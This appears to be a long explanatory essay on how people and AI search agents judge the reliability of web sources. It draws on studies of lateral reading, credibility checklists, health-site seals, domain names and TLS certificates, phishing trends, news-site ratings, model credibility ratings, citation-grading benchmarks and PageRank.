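Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable than the College's. Five historians couldn't decide between the two. Of the students, 60% chose the College's site and five (20%) chose the Academy's, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

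The College's name, logo, .org address and tidy layout misled the historians, as did the scientific look of the article, which had an abstract, references and an author with a medical degree. The students mentioned most of the same features, and some also liked the bullet points and the absence of advertising. One thought .org might mean a government subsidy. The Academy's site also had a logo, a motto and a .org address, so these features could not have helped anyone tell the two organisations apart.

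The references were especially misleading. Seven of the ten historians commented on them, and several said that citations to real journals made them trust the page more. Six of the ten references were indeed to peer-reviewed articles, while the others included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blog posts. But genuine references only show that the author found some works to cite. A reader has to open them to learn whether they support the article, and look elsewhere to learn what the author left out.

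The language models that Wan and colleagues tested were, if anything, less influenced by added references than the historians were, though the models chose between two short passages and the historians judged a whole site.

### Lateral reading, step by step

The fact-checkers did well because they hardly read the page. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's site before searching for the organisation's name. He learned from Wikipedia that it was a socially conservative association founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The entry also linked to newspaper and advocacy reports about it. After 80 seconds he went back to the article and noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out". He said he would not have understood its significance from the article alone.

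Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading* because the reader opens new browser tabs, which line up side by side. Most of the historians and students read vertically, moving up and down the original page.

A second task used an article on minimumwage.com arguing that food prices would rise and jobs would fall if the United States raised wages as Denmark had. A fact-checker looked at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page, which named the Employment Policies Institute as the site's parent. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, read its description of itself as a non-profit research organisation and called that description "profoundly not helpful".

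About half a minute into the task, she searched for the institute's name. She read the snippets, skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm. The entry quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited and seen no sign that the institute had an office. She followed the citation to a radio story and searched its text for the institute's name to confirm the quotation. She returned to minimumwage.com only after this investigation, which took a little over two minutes.

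The firm was Berman and Company, which lobbies for restaurants and hotels, and neither the site nor the institute disclosed the connection. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, compared with six historians and 40% of students. Participants who had not found the institute within five minutes got a hint that somebody else was paying for the site. Most of the historians and four-fifths of the students needed this hint.

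Lateral reading works because it relies on pages that the publisher doesn't control. Berman and Company could easily write whatever it liked on the institute's "About" page, but getting a newspaper to withdraw its reporting would have been much harder. In the costly signalling model, lateral reading raises *b*, the cost of looking reliable when one is not.

Lateral reading raises *b* only if the search reaches independent pages. One historian tried it by typing "minimum wage.com" into Google without quotation marks. She got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating, added the word "conservative", got another useless page and gave up. The successful fact-checkers knew how to phrase a query and knew the political leanings of publications. They also knew that publishers try to push their own pages up the results. They read down the list before clicking, a habit that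 Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint.

### What the fact-checkers' success does and doesn't measure

In a third task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine school students who sued California over teachers' job protections (David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur). This time the student participants were fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds compared with 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers still scored highest, with 3.6 out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the students and 2.4 for the historians.

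The gap in scores partly reflects where participants found the answer. A participant who named Welch from one questionable source scored 1, while one who named him from an established newspaper scored 3. One student got the right name from a site run by a teachers' union and didn't comment on its slant. Checking a second source is a sound habit, but this task couldn't show how many mistakes it prevents.

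One of the historians failed the task because he preferred primary sources, a rule that operators often give to agents. He spent nearly three minutes reading the original court filing, which never mentioned Welch. The preference would have helped him write a history of the case, but the parties to a lawsuit don't need to record who is funding them.

The other two tasks measured whether people understood who was behind a site, not whether its claims were true. The fact-checkers would have reached the same verdict even if the article on Danish wages had been correct in every detail. Knowing that an industry lobbyist wrote it is a good reason to look for the other side's evidence, but it doesn't establish how a higher minimum wage affects prices.

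The fact-checkers also depended on Wikipedia, SourceWatch and the press, so lateral reading can repeat any errors in the sources it finds. But it can also catch failures that no feature of the page would reveal. The CDC's rewritten vaccine page was on the agency's genuine domain, but a reader who searched for news about it would have found paediatricians and autism researchers explaining why it was wrong.

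Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that their samples were small and that other sites might have given different results. Two of the ten historians behaved much like fact-checkers, so professional training is not the whole explanation. The researchers recommend teaching lateral reading in schools, but they did not try to train anyone in this study.

### The case against checklists

Schools and libraries have usually taught people to judge web pages with checklists. Many college libraries recommend a version of five criteria from a 1998 article: authority, accuracy, objectivity, currency and coverage. The CRAAP test has a similar list (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Other checklists have as many as 30 questions about things like the author's name, contact details, references and typing errors.

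Wineburg and McGrew object that these are the features a publisher can most easily change. The Employment Policies Institute had a .org address and charitable status, and would have done well on most of them. A checklist also keeps the reader on the page, when the most useful information about the publisher is elsewhere. They conclude that checklists could make students more vulnerable to deception, though they did not compare students who used a checklist with those who didn't.

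Another problem with the lists is that they often include "accuracy" as an item, although a reader who could check accuracy would not need the other items. In practice, readers answer the easier questions and infer accuracy from those answers.

Adding up the cues also overstates the evidence when they tend to appear together. Suppose a page has a named author, a date, references and a contact address, and that each is 1.5 times as common on accurate pages as on inaccurate ones. If the four cues were independent, they would raise the probability that the page is accurate from 50% to about 84%. But professional publishers tend to supply all four, while careless ones tend to supply none. If the cues always appeared together, the last three would add no information, and the probability would be only 60%.

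One reasonable defence of checklists is that most web pages are not written by public relations firms. If careless publishers make more mistakes and also forget to name an author, a missing name is a sign of inaccuracy, even though a name is easy to add. This can be tested by counting how often each cue appears on accurate and inaccurate pages.

### Which on-page cues went with accuracy

Fallis and Fricke used Yahoo, AltaVista and Google to collect 100 web pages on how to treat a child's fever at home. They scored each page for accuracy with an instrument they had built from authoritative medical sources, then divided the pages into a more accurate group and a less accurate one. They also recorded which cues from published checklists each page carried. Comparing how often a cue appears in each group gives its likelihood ratio.

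| Cue | Result on the fever pages |
|---|---|
| HONcode logo (a seal for health websites) | Went with accuracy |
| Organization domain | Went with accuracy |
| Copyright notice | Went with accuracy |
| Named author | No correlation with accuracy |
| Author with medical credentials | No correlation with accuracy |
| Lack of currency (information not up to date) | No correlation with inaccuracy |
| Advertising | No correlation with inaccuracy |

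The 407 surveyed students most often named up-to-date content and information from health professionals as criteria, but the nearest equivalents in this table did not predict accuracy. Neither did the author's medical degree, which reassured historians and students about the College's article.

The failures are less conclusive than they look because 100 pages is a small sample. If the pages had split evenly, and 25 of the 50 more accurate ones had named an author against 18 of the 50 less accurate ones, the likelihood ratio would be 50% ÷ 36%, or about 1.4. That would make a named author a weak but useful cue. But a cue unrelated to accuracy would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the study would have had to report no correlation. The study rules out a strong effect for these cues much more firmly than a weak one.

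The cues that appeared to predict accuracy need the same caution, because on average one in 20 worthless cues will pass a test at the usual 5% threshold. The copyright notice is the most obvious candidate for a chance result, since copyright does not make medical advice correct. But it might still predict accuracy indirectly, as a sign of an organised publisher.

Frické and Fallis (2004) ran a second test in *Indicators of accuracy for answers to ready reference questions on the internet*, this time using the short factual questions people ask at a library's reference desk instead of health questions. Many of the usual checklist items, including the absence of advertising, again showed no correlation with accuracy. The pattern of links between sites, which a page's publisher only partly controls, did help to identify more accurate sites.

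So advertising was not a useful warning sign for two quite different kinds of question. On this evidence, Walther and colleagues' participants had little reason for marking down the .org page because it carried advertisements.

### What a seal certifies

The HONcode logo did well on the fever pages. That seems plausible, because a publisher can't honestly claim it without submitting to some scrutiny from an outside body. The Health on the Net Foundation, a non-profit organisation, issued the code for medical websites. *Evaluating the reliability and readability of online information on osteoporosis* lists the eight topics that certification covers: authority, complementarity, privacy, attribution, justifiability, transparency, financial disclosure and advertising policy. The foundation also carried out periodic reviews and had a process for complaints.

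Most of these topics concern how a site presents and documents its information. The code indicates that a site discloses its sources and purpose, but such a site can still be wrong. If certified pages are more accurate, the most likely reason is that careful publishers are more willing to apply for certification.

Readers probably take the seal to mean more than this. Burkell found that consumers assume a seal on a health site certifies the quality of its content, while most seals rest on proxies such as the disclosure of commercial interests. The standards behind a seal can also be hard to find. According to *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web*, people who wanted to read the standards of URAC, another organisation that accredited health sites, first had to contact its marketing department.

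Later studies of HONcode certification seem encouraging. In *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis*, the 16 certified websites out of 37 scored significantly higher than the others on two common measures of quality. *Transjugular intrahepatic portosystemic shunt (TIPS) procedure* reports the same result for the 25 certified sites out of 81 about a liver procedure, and *Quality of Web-based Information for the 10 Most Common Fractures* also found that certified sites scored higher.

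But neither measure tests accuracy. One, a set of benchmarks published in the medical journal JAMA, gives a page one point each for stating its authors, references, dates, and ownership or sponsorship. The other, DISCERN, is a questionnaire about written information on treatments, and one of its questions is whether the page makes its sources clear. HONcode also requires attribution and disclosure. Sites that meet one set of documentation standards will tend to meet another, so part of this correlation comes from the overlap in criteria.

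In the liver study, sites for medical professionals scored much higher than sites for patients on the JAMA benchmarks (an average of 3.7 out of 4, compared with 2.3), but the two groups scored almost the same on DISCERN (59.4 and 59.9). An agent that scored pages by authorship, references and dates would have strongly preferred the professional sites, but the scores on DISCERN, the fuller questionnaire, don't support that preference.

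Researchers who checked certified sites against medical facts found less evidence that certification predicts accuracy. *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web*, from 2008, describes the evidence on the accuracy of certified sites as mixed. Fallis and Fricke's positive result for the fever pages is therefore one of several conflicting findings.

The absence of the seal is even less informative than its presence. In the osteoarthritis study, 80% of sites run by for-profit organisations had the certificate, compared with 25% of those run by health care providers and none of those run by professional societies. Certification was voluntary and expensive. A rule that favoured certified sites would have chosen most of the companies in the sample over every professional society.

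### The type of publisher and the starting odds

Studies of COVID-19 pages give some more direct evidence about accuracy, but for the type of publisher rather than marks on the page. *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, a review of research from the first year of the pandemic, includes six studies that compared pages with the scientific literature or health agencies' guidelines. Two found few inaccurate statements from government sources, and three found many in material from independent users or consumers. News organisations did badly in one study and well in another.

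The models in Schuster and colleagues' study ranked invented sources in roughly this order, so on this topic, in that year, their ranking would have favored the more accurate sources. All of this evidence predates the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines.

Error rates also varied between the studies. In four of them, between 28% and 58% of websites contained inaccurate statements, and in the other two, under 10% did. A cue with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability that a page is accurate from 72% to 84% if 28% of pages are inaccurate, but from 42% to only 59% if 58% are.

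This research also shows little sign of publishers deliberately forging cues. Fallis and Fricke gathered whatever the search engines returned, at a time when few publishers had much to gain from adding a copyright notice to a page about fever. The notice is a single line of text, so any correlation with accuracy would probably disappear once agents began to favor pages that have one. The HONcode seal required an application and a review, which gave it some protection against forgery. But a publisher can copy the logo, and an agent can't tell a certified site from one with a copied logo unless it checks with the issuer.

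## What do a domain name and a TLS certificate prove?

A domain name is harder to copy than a certification seal, which a publisher can fake by pasting an image into a page. Only one party can hold a given name at a time, and the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into server addresses, directs visitors to the servers that party chose. A TLS certificate lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the right server. Together, the name and certificate are good evidence of which domain a page came from. How much they reveal about the publisher depends on the domain's ending and on what the certificate's issuer checked.

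### Who can register each ending

| Ending | Who can register a name | What the ending establishes |
|---|---|---|
| .com | Anyone who pays the fee | Nothing about the holder |
| .org | Anyone who pays the fee | Nothing about the holder, including whether it is a charity |
| .edu | Since 2001, accredited US colleges and universities; earlier holders kept their names | Usually, that the holder is an accredited US institution |
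| .gov | US federal, state, local and tribal government bodies, after a federal agency has checked them | That the holder is part of a US government |

Among the fever pages Fallis and Fricke studied, those on .org domains tended to be more accurate, but no registry rule kept less careful publishers from using .org.

The restricted endings have exceptions too. Academia.edu belongs to a company that hosts papers uploaded by its users, and it was registered in 1999, before .edu names required accreditation. In 2019 someone obtained a .gov name by posing as the mayor of Exeter, Rhode Island, and the registry later tightened its checks. Such cases are rare enough that a .gov name is still strong evidence of who holds it, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the CDC's vaccine page shows.

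Phishing means imitating a trusted party to steal passwords or payment details. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021), from the industry association APWG (Anti-Phishing Working Group), covers a sample of 2,134 phishing domains. About 72% ended in .com and under 3% in .org. The gap doesn't show that .org is safer, because there are far more .com names overall.

Each group's share of phishing domains is more useful when compared with its share of all domains. The older generic endings, which include .com and .org, made up 48% of the world's domains but 77.6% of the phishing sample. Country endings such as .uk made up 43% of all domains and 14% of the sample. Newer endings such as .xyz made up about 8% of both, so an unfamiliar new ending was not a warning sign in this sample.

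### How a site gets a certificate

Most sites use a domain-validated certificate, which they get like this:

1. The site's owner generates two linked cryptographic keys, a private one that stays on the server and a public one.
2. The owner sends the public key and the domain name to a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for domains.
3. The authority replies with a random code and asks the owner to put it somewhere that requires control of the domain, such as a set location on the site or the domain's DNS records.
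4. The authority looks for the code. If it is there, the authority signs a certificate that ties the domain name to the public key.
5. When a browser connects, the server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The browser checks the authority's signature, the domain name and the expiry date, then encrypts the connection.

Software usually issues the certificate within minutes, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, charges nothing for it. Nobody reads the site or asks for the owner's name. The certificate proves that the applicant controlled the domain when it was issued. The secured connection also stops anyone from altering the page on its way to the reader, whether or not the page is true.

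Certificate authorities have sometimes also tried to screen out dangerous sites. *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing*, by the security company Netcraft, reports that Let's Encrypt compared applications with Google's list of dangerous sites and blocked a small number of names. Every Let's Encrypt certificate that Netcraft found on a phishing site had passed both checks. A phishing site can pass the list check by applying for a certificate before it opens, when it has no record of phishing.

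### Phishing sites and the padlock

For years browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that a certificate makes possible. The padlock was informative when few criminals bothered to get certificates. The security company PhishLabs has tracked phishers' use of HTTPS since 2015 (*Abuse of HTTPS on nearly three fourths of all phishing sites*), and APWG publishes the figures. NetSec.News and ITPro's *Half of phishing sites fool users with green padlock symbols* reported some of the early figures. APWG (2018) correctly expected the share of phishing sites using HTTPS to keep climbing as free certificates became easier to get.

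| Quarter | Share of phishing sites using HTTPS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2016 | about 3% | NetSec.News |
| Q3 2017 | 25% | APWG |
| Q2 2018 | 35% | ITPro |
| Q3 2018 | 49% | ITPro |
| Q4 2019 | 74% | PhishLabs |
| Q1 2021 | 83% | APWG |
| Q2 2021 | 82% | APWG |

Honest sites adopted HTTPS over the same period. According to Google figures cited by Bitdefender, 14% of the million most popular sites supported it in 2013, and by 2023 over 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it.

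If 95% of honest sites and 83% of phishing sites have HTTPS, the rough likelihood ratio for a site with HTTPS is 95 ÷ 83, or about 1.14. Seeing HTTPS would then raise a site's probability of being honest from 50% to only 53%. If HTTPS is missing, the ratio is 5 ÷ 17, or about 0.29, and the probability falls from 50% to 23%. The exact values mean little, because the inputs come from different years and one counts page loads while the other counts sites. But they suggest that HTTPS is almost no evidence that a site is honest, though a site without it is still more likely to be a phishing site.

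The share of phishing sites that use HTTPS also varies by place. In the first quarter of 2021, it was 83% worldwide but only 56% among the sites that the security company Axur found in Brazil.

Costly signalling explains the overall trend. Once certificates were free and automatic, they cost dishonest publishers no more than honest ones.

Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that its Chrome browser would drop the padlock. Only 11% of participants in a 2021 Google study correctly understood what the icon meant, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes Google as saying that this misunderstanding was harmful because nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and therefore displayed the padlock. The FBI had told the public in 2019 not to treat the icon as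 a reason to trust a site. In September 2023, Chrome replaced it with a symbol that looks like a settings button. Chrome continued to label unencrypted sites as not secure, which fits the arithmetic above, since only a missing certificate is worth pointing out.

Phishing is an extreme case because the whole site is a forgery. A page with bad medical advice doesn't have to imitate anyone, and its publisher gets a certificate the same way a hospital does.

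### Certificates that name a company

Before issuing an extended-validation certificate, a certificate authority must confirm that the applicant is a legally registered organisation. Browsers used to display the organisation's name in the address bar, often in green. Phishers rarely obtained these certificates. PhishLabs found that 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites in early 2021 were domain-validated and that only 11 phishing sites had extended validation, all of them legitimate sites that criminals had hacked.

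Extended validation had two weaknesses as a cue to identity, although those figures make it look like a good signal. One was that company names aren't unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a genuine certificate in that name for under $200 in total. The payments company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware, and users couldn't tell the two apart in a browser that displayed only the name.

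The other weakness was that people didn't look at the company name. Google's researchers found that users behaved much the same when it was missing, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar. In Fogg's terms, the name had almost no prominence, so how people interpreted it hardly mattered. Even a reader who noticed it would have learned only that a company existed, and a firm selling worthless supplements can register honestly and pass every check.

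### Weak technical cues in combination

Registration and certificate records may be more useful when software considers many of them together. In 2020, Hounsel and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish disinformation sites from authentic news sites and other sites, using features of their domain registration, certificates and hosting. In a small live trial on new sites, it found some disinformation sites. These features exist before a site publishes its first article, when there is no content or reputation to judge.

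A cue that is unreliable on its own can still help a system that combines cues, because its meaning depends on the others. A domain registered last month is normal for a new restaurant but suspicious for a site presented as a newspaper founded in 1887. A fixed rule against new domains would penalize both sites.

Publishers can change many of these features once they know someone is checking them, for example by buying an expired domain with a long history. Most agents also never see registration or hosting records, so an operator who wants to use those records has to build the check into the search software.

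### Borrowing a good name

A *lookalike domain* resembles a trusted one. Netcraft's example was a phishing site at instagram.com-getid.com. People register only the ending of an address and the label just before it, in this case com-getid.com. Whoever registered that name could put anything in front of it, including "instagram". The site's certificate was valid because the applicant controlled com-getid.com.

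Lookalike domains also spread false news. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice seized 32 domains from a Russian influence campaign known as Doppelganger, including one that imitated the Washington Post's name but ended in .pm. A filter that compares complete domain names stops these easily, but a model may accept them if it relies on a familiar word in the address.

A *hijacked subdomain* is harder to catch because the domain is genuine. Organisations often create a subdomain, point it at a rented cloud service and later cancel the service without removing the DNS record. An attacker who claims the abandoned service controls what appears at the subdomain. In early 2025 a group that the security company Infoblox calls Hazy Hawk took over several subdomains of cdc.gov this way and used them for spam and scams. OpenAI's sample permit list would have allowed the hijacked pages, because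 it covers the CDC's domain and therefore its subdomains.

The third route is *user uploads*, where the owner keeps control of the domain. In 2023 scammers placed PDF advertisements for hacking services on the official sites of several US states, counties and universities, in some cases through forms that accepted files from the public. An operator who knows about an upload folder can exclude it by its path in Anthropic's search tool. Spammers also rent space on reputable sites with the owner's consent.

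The hijacked subdomains and the uploaded files all used real .gov names. Registration rules limit who can get a .gov name, but they don't control who can publish under it.

### How far expert ratings of news sites agree

Anyone can register a .com or .org domain, so an operator needs other information to distinguish between news sites that use them. Several organisations sell or publish ratings of news sites. NewsGuard scores sites on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content, correct errors and separate news from opinion, and it treats sites that score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale.

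Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 domains. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation. The experts broadly agreed on the order of sites but gave some sites very different scores.

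| Site | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These scores run from 0 (lowest quality) to 1. An operator who accepted only sites scoring above 0.60 would accept the Chicago Tribune under two of the ratings and reject it under the third. The same cut-off would reject 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated, partly because the fact-checkers mostly rated low-quality sites.

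Agreement between experts is encouraging, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The ratings also cover transparency and bias, and a site can be open about its owners and still get things wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias shared by all the rating organisations would carry over into the combined score.

### How well models reproduce the ratings

An agent without access to a rating service may rely on what its model learned about a site in training. Yang and Menczer (2023) tested this in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. They compared the scores with the combined expert ratings from Lin and colleagues' collection.

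The models agreed closely with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, but only moderately with the experts, at 0.50. If any two models had only the experts' view in common, their correlation would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual figure is much higher, so the models must share something else, perhaps the same opinions in their training data. An operator who polls several models about a site therefore learns less from their agreement than it seems.

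Larger models more often gave no rating for a site, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Only 41% of the sites received a score from all nine models. In a sample of 200 sites that the researchers checked by hand, some models mistook one organisation for another. Five of the nine attributed aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. Neither site was a forgery, but a forger could exploit the same error with a lookalike domain.

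The models also leaned towards liberal American sources. When Yang and Menczer told the models to answer as a political independent, the models' ratings moved closer to the experts', and when they assigned the models a party, the ratings shifted in that party's favour. An operator who gives an agent a political persona could therefore change which news sites it rates as reliable without mentioning sources.

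The models in this test date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Newer models may have been trained on information about more sites, but no model's training data can include the reputation of a site that appeared after training ended. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding AI Judgment* that three models of the same generation associated credibility with particular linguistic features. A new publisher could imitate these features as easily as any other element of style.

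Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tried to rate sites without using their reputation. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains and hid the domain names. A model then searched the web for evidence about each article and judged whether it was factual, mixed or misleading. The researchers combined these judgements into a prediction of the site's MBFC factuality rating, giving recent articles more weight:

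weight = 1 ÷ (year of the site's latest article − year of this article + 1)

If the latest article is from 2026, articles from that year have a weight of 1, those from 2025 have 1/2 and those from 2023 have 1/4. The weighted method matched MBFC's rating for 95% of sites, compared with 90% when every article counted equally. The improvement suggests that a site's older articles can misrepresent its current quality.

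A rival method, adapted from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), asks a model questions about the outlet itself and scored 85%. Most of its errors were on 30 domains that appeared after the models' release. Eldifrawi and colleagues' method avoids this weakness, but it has to check many articles from each site, so it no longer uses the site's name as a shortcut.

### From a site's rating to a single article

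Rating a whole site means assuming that all of its articles are of similar quality, which Lin and colleagues concede is rarely, perhaps never, true. Poor sites often reprint accurate news agency reports, and good sites make mistakes. Lin and colleagues don't estimate how often a site's rating is wrong about an individual article.

Suppose 95% of articles on highly rated sites are accurate, compared with 60% on poorly rated ones, and an agent chooses from 1,000 articles from each group. If it permits only highly rated sites, it lets in 50 inaccurate articles and shuts out 600 accurate ones. This restriction may still be worthwhile if the agent has plenty of articles to choose from. But if the only detailed account of an obscure topic is on a poorly rated site, the restriction may leave the agent with nothing.

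The chance that a retrieved article is wrong could also be far higher than the site's overall record suggests, because the agent doesn't pick articles at random. If someone asks whether there is evidence for an unusual claim, the search tends to return pages that make it, including the one bad article on an otherwise excellent site.

### Grading agents by the sites they cite

Some evaluations now score an agent partly on the reputation of its sources. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, assess research agents on several measures, one of which is "domain authoritativeness". Software collects the links in a report and reduces each to its root domain, so that a link to one Nature article becomes nature.com. A language model then gives each domain a score from 1 to 10:

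| Score | Kind of source |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Government agencies, leading academic institutions |
| 7–8 | Established news organisations |
| 4–6 | General commercial sites |
| 1–3 | Social media, unverified blogs |

The result is the average score as a percentage. A report that cites a government agency (10), a newspaper (8) and a blog (2) gets 67%. Only the root domain counts, so a hijacked subdomain or an uploaded PDF would get the same score as the agency's own work.

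DREAM also has a separate factuality score. For this, a model extracts the report's main claims and searches for evidence for and against each one, whether or not the report gave a citation. The two scores ranked three open-source agents very differently:

| Agent | Authority of cited domains | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 85.1 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 18.0 | 58.2 |
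| Tongyi Deep Research | 3.4 | 55.1 |

The comparison covers three agents, so it shows only that a report can have a high authority score and many errors. It doesn't show that reputable sources make reports worse. Smolagents and Tongyi scored low on authority mainly because they cited almost nothing. LangChain's agent cited reputable domains, but the cited pages often didn't support its claims.

The authority score can also vary widely with the choice of judge. On one set of questions, Smolagents scored 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 13 with Kimi K2.5 and 61 with DeepSeek V3.2. LangChain's agent scored between 84 and 87 with all three judges, so the measure is probably unstable mostly for reports with few citations.

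In another experiment, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 false claims and matched each to a real page that appeared to support it. They linked the claim that cracking your knuckles wears away cartilage to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose site hosts papers by outside researchers, and the claim that the Earth is flat to Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. The claims got almost full marks on an existing test that checks only whether a citation supports the sentence, while DREAM's factuality score fell as the share of false claims rose. The NIH link would presumably get a 9 or 10 on the authority rubric. The researchers picked the claims by hand, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

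Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, improve on a single scale by making the score depend on the subject. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search models and analysed 761,495 citations. A model classified each cited page by subject and type of publisher, and the researchers looked up the combination in a table of scores from 1 to 5. Three of its ten rows are:

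| Subject | Official institution | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums get the top score for programming because developers test each other's answers there. A score of 1 or 2 counts as unsuitable, and 27.1% of the citations received one. Differences between providers, rather than between models from the same provider, accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, which suggests that the search system influences the type of source more than the model does.

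A panel of 100 specialists scored the combinations independently and largely agreed with the table. The table therefore reflects expert opinion about types of source fairly well, but nobody checked whether the pages in each cell were accurate. The "official" category includes non-profit organisations, so the American College of Pediatricians' article on bullying could get a 5 as a medical source. The CDC's rewritten vaccine page could also get a 5, while a careful doctor's personal blog would get a 1.

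Seo and colleagues also measured whether each answer represented its source faithfully, and 30.6% of citations failed. Models that did well on one measure often did poorly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 30.1% and 12.3%. Checking both is better than checking one, but a model that faithfully repeats a false statement from an official page passes both checks.

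A model can also cite an unsuitable source and still answer correctly. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic's cited the NIH while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. The NIH page would be more useful to a reader checking the answer, but the difference in suitability scores doesn't reflect a difference in accuracy, since all the models gave the same answer.

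Of these measures, only DREAM's factuality score tests whether a claim is true when the cited page is wrong. It runs a new web search, so the judge model again has to choose which pages to rely on.

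## Are highly ranked and widely linked pages more accurate?

Search engines have to rank pages without being able to check most of the claims on them. In the late 1990s, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, addressed this by scoring each page based on the links to it from other pages. They called the score PageRank, and several research teams have since compared it with pages' accuracy, judged against medical guidelines and other standards.

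### How PageRank works

A page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it:

PageRank of page *p* = (1 − *d*) ÷ *N* + *d* × sum of (PageRank of *q* ÷ number of links on *q*), over every page *q* that links to *p*

*N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides most of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also gets a small fixed amount. The score equals the share of time an imaginary reader would spend on the page if she clicked a random link 85% of the time and jumped to a random page the other 15%.

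Since the scores depend on one another, a computer starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. Suppose the web has only three pages. A hospital links to a charity and a newspaper, the charity links to the newspaper, and the newspaper links to the hospital.

| Page | Incoming links | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
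| Hospital | Newspaper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.454 | 0.388 |
| Charity | Hospital | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.215 |
| Newspaper | Hospital, charity | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.355 | 0.397 |

The hospital and the charity have one incoming link each, but the hospital has almost twice the score. Its link comes from the newspaper, which has the highest score and links to no other page. The charity gets only half of what the hospital passes on.

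The calculation does not use the pages' content. If the newspaper replaced its article with a false one, its score would stay at 0.397 until somebody added or removed a link.

Google's browser toolbar used to display a version of PageRank on a scale from 0 to 10. *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005) explains that the raw scores are tiny because they add up to 1 across the whole web, and that Google did not disclose how it converted them to the toolbar scale. A page's PageRank, unlike its search rank, is the same for every search.

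### What a link can mean

Using PageRank as a sign of quality means treating each link as an endorsement. A link is evidence of accuracy only if the person who made it could tell accurate pages from inaccurate ones and cared about the difference. A psychiatrist who recommends a page about depression probably meets both conditions, but someone who links to a celebrity gossip site for entertainment need not meet either.

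People also link to pages they disagree with. When paediatricians and journalists criticised the CDC's rewritten vaccine page, any link they included to show readers the new wording would have counted in the page's favour. Other links are advertisements or standard menu items, and some come from link farms, groups of sites that exist only to raise another site's score. Links also stay up after the pages they point to have changed, since few people recheck the links in their old articles.

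### Two studies of depression websites

Griffiths and Christensen tested PageRank on 24 websites about depression. They chose the sites from a directory compiled by human editors, picking three at random for each PageRank toolbar score from 0 to 7. Two health professionals compared each site with 20 statements from treatment guidelines produced at Oxford, for example that antidepressants are not addictive. A site got one point for each statement it correctly endorsed, and the average score was only 3.6 out of 20.

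The correlation between PageRank and this score was 0.59. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the site with the higher PageRank would be the better of two randomly chosen sites about 70% of the time, which is useful but far from enough to settle a medical question. Three people with a history of depression also rated the sites with the DISCERN questionnaire, and their ratings had a similar correlation with the score (0.62). DISCERN ratings by health professionals had a higher correlation (0.80).

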